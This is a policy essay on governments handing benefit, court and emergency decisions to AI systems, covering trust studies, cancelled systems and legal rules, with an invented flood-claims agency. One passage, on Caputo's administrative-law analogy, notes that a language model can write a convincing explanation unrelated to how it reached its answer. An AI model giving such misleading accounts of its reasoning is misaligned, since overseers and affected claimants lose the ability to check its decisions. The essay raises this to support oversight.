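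The recent growth in federal AI use coincides with improvements in software at least as closely as with the pandemic. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, counted AI uses at 11 agencies. The total rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Generative AI accounted for nearly half of the increase, growing from 32 uses to 282. By then the worst of the pandemic was over and ChatGPT had been public for a year or two. Budget pressure could still have contributed, and agencies that went digital in 2020 may have found AI easier to adopt later.

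A proper test would need the date each agency bought each system and a measure of the pressure the agency was under at the time. The food-stamp penalties that begin in October 2027 may allow something close to such a test if states publish what they buy.

Governments seldom find out whether the tools saved money, either. Half of the 36 countries in the OECD's survey say they consider evidence of potential efficiency or savings when deciding whether to adopt AI, but only 10 measure any financial or other impact afterwards. An agency that buys a system to get through a budget squeeze will often not know whether it helped.

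### Trust without control

Across 30 OECD countries, only 52% of people trust their government to use their personal data for legitimate purposes, according to the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook*.

Wuttke and colleagues tested how people in Britain react when AI takes over routine government work. Their 1,198 participants, from an online panel, each read short descriptions of tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions. For each topic, participants were randomly assigned to read about human officials, an efficient AI system, or the same system with one serious drawback. The drawback was that the state could no longer manage without the system, citizens could hardly challenge it, or nobody could explain its decisions.

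The efficient system raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised people's sense of losing control from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a seven-point scale. Among participants who read a description that included a drawback, that sense rose to about 5.4, trust fell below its level under human officials, and between 66% and 71% wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues conclude that efficiency raises trust at first, but that trust may fall as people learn what the delegation involves.

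The trade-off is plausible, but the wording of the descriptions probably exaggerates both sides of it. The human tax officials are slow and make careless mistakes, while the AI finishes in seconds. One of the two questions about trust was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions". Participants may have given higher ratings for speed, and might have rated an office with more staff just as highly.

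The descriptions of the drawbacks have a similar problem. In the tax version, respondents read about a system that people can hardly challenge, in which "an anonymous machine" makes the most important decisions. They then rate whether "anonymous forces" beyond their control make decisions that affect their lives. The description of dependence goes further and presents a failure, in which staff have been laid off, the tax returns of self-employed people contain systematic errors, and no one left on staff can find the cause. People might also lose trust in a human tax office that had failed as badly, but the experiment doesn't include one for comparison.

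The paper gives 45.4% both as the share of people in the human condition who wanted more AI and as the share who felt a lack of control, so one of the two may be an error. If the first is right, the share wanting more AI was lower, at 23%, among those who read about the efficient system, perhaps because they felt the state already had enough.

### Budgets, experts and emergencies

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people to judge decisions about the EU budget made by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by both together. Participants thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say. They saw no difference between politicians alone and politicians working with AI in the fairness of the process or the quality of the results. They tended to consider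 AI illegitimate as the sole decision-maker.

People may therefore accept a great deal of delegation as long as a politician remains involved. Starke and Lünich's participants could not know how much the politician in the mixed arrangement decided. Most citizens cannot know this either, because a budget that a minister signs after seven minutes looks much like one she has worked through.

Emergencies seem to make people more willing to hand over decisions, at least to experts. For *Pandemics Meet Democracy* (2020), Francesc Amat and colleagues surveyed people in Spain early in the pandemic. They found a sharp rise in support for technocratic government, in which experts rather than politicians decide, and a willingness to give up individual freedom. This supports the argument that crises weaken opposition to delegation. But the experts people had in mind in spring 2020 were presumably doctors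 and scientists, who can explain their decisions in public, so the finding may not extend to automated systems. The survey also doesn't show whether these attitudes lasted beyond the first months of the pandemic.

None of these three studies varies both crisis and AI. Wuttke and colleagues come closest, by accident, because their description of human welfare officials mentions that claims can take months in an economic downturn. But everyone who read about those officials read the same sentence, so the study cannot show how a downturn affects people's views.

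The missing experiment would need to describe decisions by officials and decisions by AI, each in normal times and in an emergency. Suppose 60% of people accept decisions by officials in normal times and 40% accept decisions by AI, but in an emergency 45% accept officials' decisions and 50% accept AI's. The emergency would have moved AI from 20 points behind to 5 points ahead. A study of AI in normal times would show only the 20-point gap, and a study of emergencies that didn't mention AI would show neither gap.

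### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Redden and colleagues found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They asked experts in each country and searched news reports and official documents between February and September 2020. Thirty-three of the systems were in North America, and 32 were in policing and law.

Not all of these were reversals. In 18 cases a public body banned a technology in advance, usually facial recognition, though some police forces may already have tried it. Three systems ended during development, nine ended after a pilot, and the remaining 31 had been in use.

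The researchers recorded every factor that contributed to each decision. The 61 systems have 147 factors between them, an average of 2.4 each.

| Factor in the decision | Systems |
|---|---|
| Concern inside government about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
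| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

The 19 cases of "legal action" include nine in which city councils banned facial recognition or predictive policing after years of campaigning by local groups. Most of the legal challenges came from people the systems had harmed or from organisations such as unions and civil liberties groups.

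These totals are the best available evidence on whether reversal comes from outside the agency, and they only partly support the prediction that it does. Of the 31 systems that had been in use, at least 18 ended after a government review or a legal challenge, and 17 had drawn critical media coverage, so outside pressure was clearly common. But the most frequent factor overall was the government's own doubt about whether the system worked, even though quiet internal cancellations are the easiest to miss.

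Because the factors overlap, the totals cannot show who forced each cancellation. The 31 systems that officials doubted might include nearly all of the systems that campaigners, journalists or courts attacked, or none of them. Officials who are losing an argument about discrimination may also prefer to say the software was ineffective.

The German state of Baden-Württemberg commissioned an independent evaluation of its trial of PRECOBS, a system for predicting crime, and used the results in deciding to stop in 2019. Los Angeles police stopped using a similar system, PredPol, in 2020, 11 years after the start date that Redden and colleagues give. Their case studies include start and end dates for a dozen systems. The median time between the two dates is about four years, though some of these systems never got past planning or a trial.

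### Cancelled out of how many?

The study can't give a cancellation rate because nobody knew how many systems existed. If the countries had 1,000 systems in total in 2020, 61 would be about 6% of them, and if they had 10,000, it would be about 0.6%. Redden and colleagues recommend public registers partly for this reason, but only 6 of the 36 countries in the OECD's latest survey have an open one.

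Even the American inventory would not solve the problem. Brookings points out that some agencies give their entries no permanent identifier, so researchers cannot track a system from one year to the next. A tool that disappears from the list may have been discontinued, renamed or merged into something larger.

Many projects probably end without anyone outside noticing. Régis and colleagues quote an estimate that more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other projects. If government projects fail at anything near that rate, hundreds of the systems now in the American inventory will never reach regular use. An agency that drops a system at this stage is in a sense reversing its own decision, and this does little harm because no claimant has yet depended on the system.

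The researchers ended their search in September 2020, weeks after England abandoned its exam model, so their study cannot show whether governments retired the tools they adopted during the pandemic once it had passed. A new search, starting from systems that agencies introduced in 2020 and 2021, would test this directly.

### Fewer recorded failures

If agencies rarely cancel automated systems, it may be because the systems work, or because nobody outside the agencies has learned that they don't. Niu tried to study the second possibility with data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. For each country and year, he recorded whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, contained any incident. He compared this with the country's score the year before on a United Nations index of online public services, which runs from 0 to 1. He used the index as a measure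 of how far the state had digitised its administration.

In his main model, a rise of 0.1 in a country's score goes with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that the database has any incident from that country the following year. The estimate is very uncertain. After adjusting for the small number of countries (ten), the 95% range runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about one. A second model gives a clearer result but uses only six countries, because the other four had incidents in every year or in none.

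Niu's measures also have problems. The database covers AI failures of every kind, so an accident with a company's self-driving car counts as much as a wrongful benefit decision. It is not obvious why better online public services would reduce news reports of such accidents. The United Nations publishes its index only every second year, so half of the yearly scores must be repeated or estimated, and the 80 observations contain less information than 80 separate measurements would.

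If the pattern is nonetheless real, it would fit Niu's argument that digital administration widens the verification gap and absorbs failures before the public hears of them, but it would fit equally well with governments making fewer mistakes.

Suppose a country has 100 serious failures a year, each with a 5% chance of reaching the press. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The country then digitises its services. If better systems cut the failures to 20, the chance of at least one report falls to 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 64%. If there are still 100 failures, but complaints now go into an online form that cuts each failure's chance of reaching the press to 1%, the chance of at least one report falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 63%. The database alone would show almost the same improvement in both cases, although five times as many people are harmed in the second.

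Niu finds that digitisation made no clear difference to the number of incidents per person in countries that had any, and he takes this as a sign that digitisation affects whether failures become visible. The finding does little to help choose between the two explanations, because the number would change under either one. In the invented country, the expected number of reports falls from five to one in both cases.

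He also points to Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which highly digitised governments did great harm before they stopped. Robodebt is an imperfect example of hidden failure, because the press exposed its errors long before the government ended it. The people it harmed could not make the government act on those errors.

Determining whether a system is safer or just draws fewer complaints would require a count of errors that doesn't rely on complaints, such as an audit of randomly chosen decisions. Only 11 of the 36 countries in the OECD's survey audit their AI systems after deploying them.

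## Legal limits and their emergency exceptions

The law determines whether governments must check AI systems before using them, and whether an emergency lets them skip the checks.

An invented flood agency shows how the rules differ. In November 2026 a river floods several towns, and 12,000 households claim money for emergency repairs. The agency has 40 caseworkers, who work seven hours a day and need an hour for each claim, so the last household would wait 43 working days. A minister promises every household a decision within 48 hours. The agency wants a language model to read the photographs, bills and letters and decide the claims. If caseworkers reviewed every decision in two working days, they would have 2.8 minutes for each. If the model paid three-quarters of the claims by itself and caseworkers reviewed only the 3,000 proposed refusals, they would have about 11 minutes for each.

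### What the EU counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and, among the systems it allows, places the heaviest duties on those it classes as "high-risk". Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the high-risk category for public benefits, which covers systems that authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential assistance, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" it.

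The flood tool would almost certainly count as high-risk, even if a caseworker signed every decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of high-risk tools, including one that recommends unemployment benefit decisions to an official, one that ranks applications when staff are short, and one that only flags possible fraud. The category therefore depends more on effective authority than on formal authority.

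Some supporting tools are exempt, such as a chatbot that tells an official a claimant's age. A chatbot that answers legal questions about the claimant's case is high-risk. Software that summarises medical reports is also exempt if the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This condition is sensible, but it depends on officials having time to meet it. A similar tool could omit page 41 from its summary of Irene Walsh's file and still be exempt because the office's rules told the examiner to read the file, even though she had only seven minutes to do so.

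The AI Act has a similar category for courts and alternative dispute resolution. According to the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a tool that drafts judgments is high-risk. So is a tool that extracts facts from repetitive cases, finds similar decisions and suggests text for the ruling. Frankfurt's Frauke closely resembles this second tool. Software that only transcribes hearings is not in the category.

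These categories leave out many of the decisions that governments delegate under budget pressure. The benefits category excludes claims from companies, so it would protect a flooded family but not a flooded bakery that trades as a company. Neither category covers choosing which contracts to cancel or which regulations to repeal. The AI Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would probably not have covered Robodebt's income averaging.

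### An exception to the procedure, but not to the standards

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, sets out what human oversight of a high-risk system requires. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

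The AI Act does not set a minimum review time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. A trained caseworker with 2.8 minutes per case and a "reject" button might satisfy the act's wording, although the experiments on reviewers suggest she would miss many mistakes. The act is more specific about biometric identification, usually requiring at least two people to confirm a match separately.

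Before anyone uses a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the act's requirements. For benefits and court tools, providers carry out this check themselves. A public agency must also assess how its use of the system could affect fundamental rights, and register that use in an EU database.

In emergencies, Article 46 allows a national market surveillance authority, which enforces the act, to let a system into use before its conformity assessment is complete. The European Commission's *Recital 130* justifies this on the grounds that getting new technology quickly may be crucial for people's health and safety. The authority must have exceptional reasons of public security, life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. A flood that leaves families in damp, unheated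 houses might qualify, but a budget deficit or an ordinary backlog would not.

The exception is limited because the authority must still conclude that the system meets the act's standards for testing, documentation, data and oversight. An agency that prepared its tool a year before the flood could show this quickly, but one that wrote its prompt the morning after probably could not. The ordinary procedure is only a self-assessment, so a hurried agency might find it easier than convincing an outside authority.

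Civil protection authorities can start using a system without permission and request it during or after use, but only for exceptional reasons of public security or when someone's life or physical safety is in imminent danger. This exception might cover a tool that directs rescue boats, but it would rarely cover one that decides repair payments. If permission is later refused, the agency must stop using the system at once and discard all its results. The flood agency could then have to decide 12,000 claims again, and it is unclear what would happen to money already paid.

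Other EU countries and the Commission have 15 days to object after learning of an authorisation. An agency that kept the minister's promise would have finished deciding the claims 13 days before that deadline.

An authorisation lasts for a "limited period" while the provider completes the conformity assessment, but the act sets no maximum number of days. If the assessment finds nothing wrong, the exception ends and the agency can keep the system. The act therefore limits how long an agency can use an unassessed system, but not how long it can delegate decisions to that system, so an emergency tool can become permanent without anyone deciding whether the agency still needs it.

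### A start date that moved

The flood agency would not need Article 46 in November 2026. The duties for benefits and court systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Its stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

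The postponement delays the duties by 16 months and also limits which systems must meet them. A system already in use on 2 December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The flood agency could therefore use its model for three years and nine months without meeting the high-risk requirements, which is probably much longer than an emergency authorisation would last.

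The exemption also applies to a system's type and model rather than to each copy. If a vendor supplies one agency before December 2027, it can keep selling the same design to others. This rewards agencies for buying early and gives vendors a reason to leave an old design alone, even if circumstances change and the design needs improvement. The policy could then drift much as Hacker, Pierson and Thelen describe.

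*Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) argues that since 2024 the United States, the EU and China have all moved towards looser regulation that favours innovation over precaution. The postponement fits this pattern. So does the weaker duty to make staff competent with AI, which now requires agencies to support their staff's learning but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. But the same regulation also banned AI-generated sexual images of real people without their consent and gave the Commission's AI Office new powers of investigation.

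### Decisions based only on automation

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies to the flood agency. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the person has explicitly consented, or when a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. Consent would be a poor basis here because a family that needs a new roof can hardly refuse, so the agency would probably need a statute authorising its automated decisions.

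Germany's administrative procedure law permits a fully automated decision only if another law allows it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgement. Under this rule, an automated system could perhaps pay a fixed sum to every household inside a mapped flood zone, but it could not decide by itself whether a repair was "reasonable".

The agency might argue that its caseworkers make the decisions, because each one reviews the model's output for 2.8 minutes. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on the score. A court could apply the same reasoning to a model whose output caseworkers almost always accept.

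The July 2026 regulation, known as the AI omnibus, did not amend the GDPR. The Commission had proposed rewriting Article 22 in a separate package in November 2025.

Britain has gone further in allowing automation. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with new rules that took effect in early 2026. Agencies may generally make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, provided that they tell people, let them respond, and offer them human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The flood agency could therefore let the model decide all 12,000 claims, but the stricter rules could apply if it asked claimants about disabilities, perhaps to identify the most urgent cases.

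### Waivers, impact levels and statutes

In April 2025, the US White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which set rules for federal agencies' use of AI. The memorandum classifies AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, including on access to important government services. Agencies had until April 2026 to put minimum practices in place for such systems, including testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal.

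An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system by finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Unlike the European exception, a waiver could cover a lack of staff. The officer must track waivers and report them to the budget office. However, waivers have no fixed end date, and the officer works for the agency that wants the tool. A waiver also doesn't grant powers that a statute withholds, so it would not have made the cancellation of the humanities grants lawful.

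Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, instead ties human involvement to a system's likely impact. Departments complete a questionnaire that places a system at one of four impact levels. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, where effects are brief or probably reversible, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels. The flood agency's answer about reversibility could therefore matter more than whether there is an emergency. A late repair payment may look reversible to a department but not to a family whose house has meanwhile become uninhabitable. The directive covers rule-based systems, so it would apply to a system like Robodebt.

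In Australia, the national disaster payment is part of social security law, which already lets computer programs make decisions, so an agency could automate it. A new payment under another statute might need its own provision. The Australian government accepted the Robodebt inquiry's call for a consistent legal framework and consulted on one in late 2024, but it does not seem to have enacted a general law. A related reform takes effect on 10 December 2026, a few weeks after the invented flood. It will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to describe in their privacy policies how they use computers to make decisions that significantly affect people.

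| Rules | What the flood agency could do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, before December 2027 | Use the model without the high-risk duties | Until August 2030, unless the design changes significantly from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Use it after a self-assessment, or earlier with emergency permission | Permission lasts until the assessment is finished |
| GDPR | Decide without a person if a statute allows it | As long as the statute lasts |
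| United Kingdom | Decide without a person, but offer human review | No fixed limit |
| United States, federal | Use it after tests, or with a waiver from its own AI officer | No fixed limit |
| Canada, federal | Decide without a person at the two lower impact levels | No fixed limit |
| Australia | Decide without a person if a statute allows it | As long as the statute lasts |

### Lessons from administrative law

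These rules mostly describe how to delegate. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, asks when delegation is acceptable. He writes about using AI to govern AI, but he draws on American administrative law, which has long dealt with a similar problem because Congress gives power to agencies that know more than it does and may have different goals. A benefits office is in much the same position when it uses a language model whose output it cannot fully check.

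Caputo draws several conditions for delegation from this history. Delegation should have a specific and limited purpose, with a principle clear enough to guide whoever receives the power. Some decisions may be too important to delegate. Agencies must consider the whole record and give the real reasons for a decision, not a plausible justification invented later. The public should be able to take part. Caputo also stresses that relying on someone more competent is often sensible, since Congress could not do every agency's work itself.

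For the flood, this would favour giving the model a narrow task. "Pay 2,000 to each household in the mapped zone if water entered a living room" gives it a clear principle, unlike "decide which claims are deserving". Even the narrow rule needs interpretation, because someone must decide whether a converted basement is a living room. The Supreme Court recognised this need in *Bowsher v. Synar*, which concerned a budget formula. The agency might also let only people make accusations of fraud, since a wrong accusation does more harm than a delayed payment.

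The requirement that an agency give its real reasons is harder to meet. A court can compare an agency's explanation with its emails and testimony, as the judge did in the humanities case. A language model can write a convincing explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. Caputo suggests that tools for examining a model's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning could eventually reveal more than courts can learn about human agencies, but an agency choosing a commercial product in two days cannot count on them.

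Another weakness of the analogy is that Congress often delegates because an agency has shown expertise, whereas the flood agency would be delegating before it knew how well the model handles flood claims. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and does not discuss emergencies. The agency could not consult the public within 48 hours, for example, so it would have to do so before the flood, on a standing rule for emergency payments.

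### What each safeguard would cost

The agency wanted the tool to save time, and safeguards add delay. But some safeguards can be carried out before the flood or after the payments, when delay does less harm.

Publishing the prompt before a disaster would barely slow the flood agency. It would also prevent officials from widening a system's scope as quietly, because outsiders could see when "find urgent claims" became "find suspicious claims". A more serious objection is that people could tailor their claims to the published test. Mark and Morison report that France's family benefits agency refused to release its scoring code, arguing that this would "give fraudsters the keys". That argument is stronger for fraud detection than for eligibility, since claimants are entitled to know what qualifies them for help.

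Publication rules also need enforcement. Mark and Morison cite an audit that found only 5% of the AI systems reported by Dutch public bodies in the public register. Britain's register contained little even after the government made reporting mandatory.

It takes more work to produce an error rate than a prompt. Checking 200 of the 12,000 decisions from scratch would take 200 hours, which is more than a third of the staff's time during the 48 hours but less than one day's work for the whole office the following week. If 10 of the 200 were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 2% and 9%. That range is narrow enough to show whether the model is roughly as good as the caseworkers or far worse, and it would give the agency a reason to stop using the model before a court forced it to.

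Requiring officials to record their reasons would help stop them from approving decisions they have not checked. Suppose a caseworker has 2.8 minutes for each of 12,000 decisions. Writing a reason for two minutes would take 71% of that time and leave less than a minute to look at the evidence. If she reviewed only the 3,000 refusals, she would have 11 minutes for each, and writing a reason would take about 18% of that time. Requiring reasons only for refusals therefore seems a better use of her time, although the agency would catch fewer mistaken payments.

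Software can save the prompt, the documents it used and the original draft at very little cost. The AI Act will require agencies to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short, since under Robodebt the Australian government pursued people over income earned up to five years earlier.

Letting people appeal to a human reviewer limits the harm once an agency has stopped reviewing individual cases, and it adds no work in the first 48 hours. If a fifth of the 3,000 refused households appealed and each appeal took an hour, the 40 caseworkers could hear them all in just over two days. But many people will not have the energy to appeal after losing their homes. An appeal also does little good if the reviewer sees only the model's summary, or if the agency corrects one household's claim and repeats the mistake in the next thousand.

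Keeping enough staff to do the work without an automated system would make it easier to stop using the system later. The rules discussed here mostly concern the people who oversee a system, not whether enough people remain to replace it. The original 2019 version of Canada's directive came closer to addressing this by requiring contingency plans or backup systems at the two highest impact levels. An agency could have its caseworkers decide claims without the model one day a month, which would take about 5% of their working time, or the equivalent of two full-time jobs in an office of 40. This would preserve their skills and let the agency regularly compare their decisions with the model's, although caseworkers might still be slower without it.

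Practice would not help an agency that had let most of its staff go, as the appeals agency did. Sharing trained staff with other agencies would cost less than keeping them all on in quiet years, but it would fail if those agencies faced the same flood or pandemic.

### Do expiry dates work?

An expiry date is the most direct safeguard against emergency tools that outlast the emergency. It need not slow anything down during the crisis, but it can cause trouble if thousands of claims are still waiting when it arrives. Evidence from emergency laws and budget rules is mixed on whether such dates work.

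Some emergency measures have ended on schedule, while others have been extended or made permanent. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 set a two-year limit on most of its temporary powers, and most of them lapsed in March 2022. The EU's suspension of its fiscal rules also ended. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and extended the other two, which it kept renewing until they lapsed in 2020, more than 14 years after the original date. Congress also extended the cut in Medicare payments past its expiry date, because the extension counted as a saving.

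Not every renewal is a failure, and these examples cannot show what would have happened without an expiry date. They do suggest that expiry dates are least effective when an agency has come to rely on the power or money that is due to expire. An agency that had replaced most of its staff with an automated system would rely on that system in the same way.

Under the AI Act, the Commission's powers to adopt certain detailed rules last five years and renew automatically unless the European Parliament or the member states object. With a similar clause, the flood tool would stay in use unless someone objected. If it instead stopped after 90 days unless an outside reviewer renewed it, the agency would have to make a case for keeping it. The reviewer could ask for the measured error rate, the results of appeals and proof that caseworkers could still do the job themselves. Without that proof, the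 reviewer might face the same choice as the director of the appeals agency, between keeping a faulty tool and leaving thousands of people without a decision.
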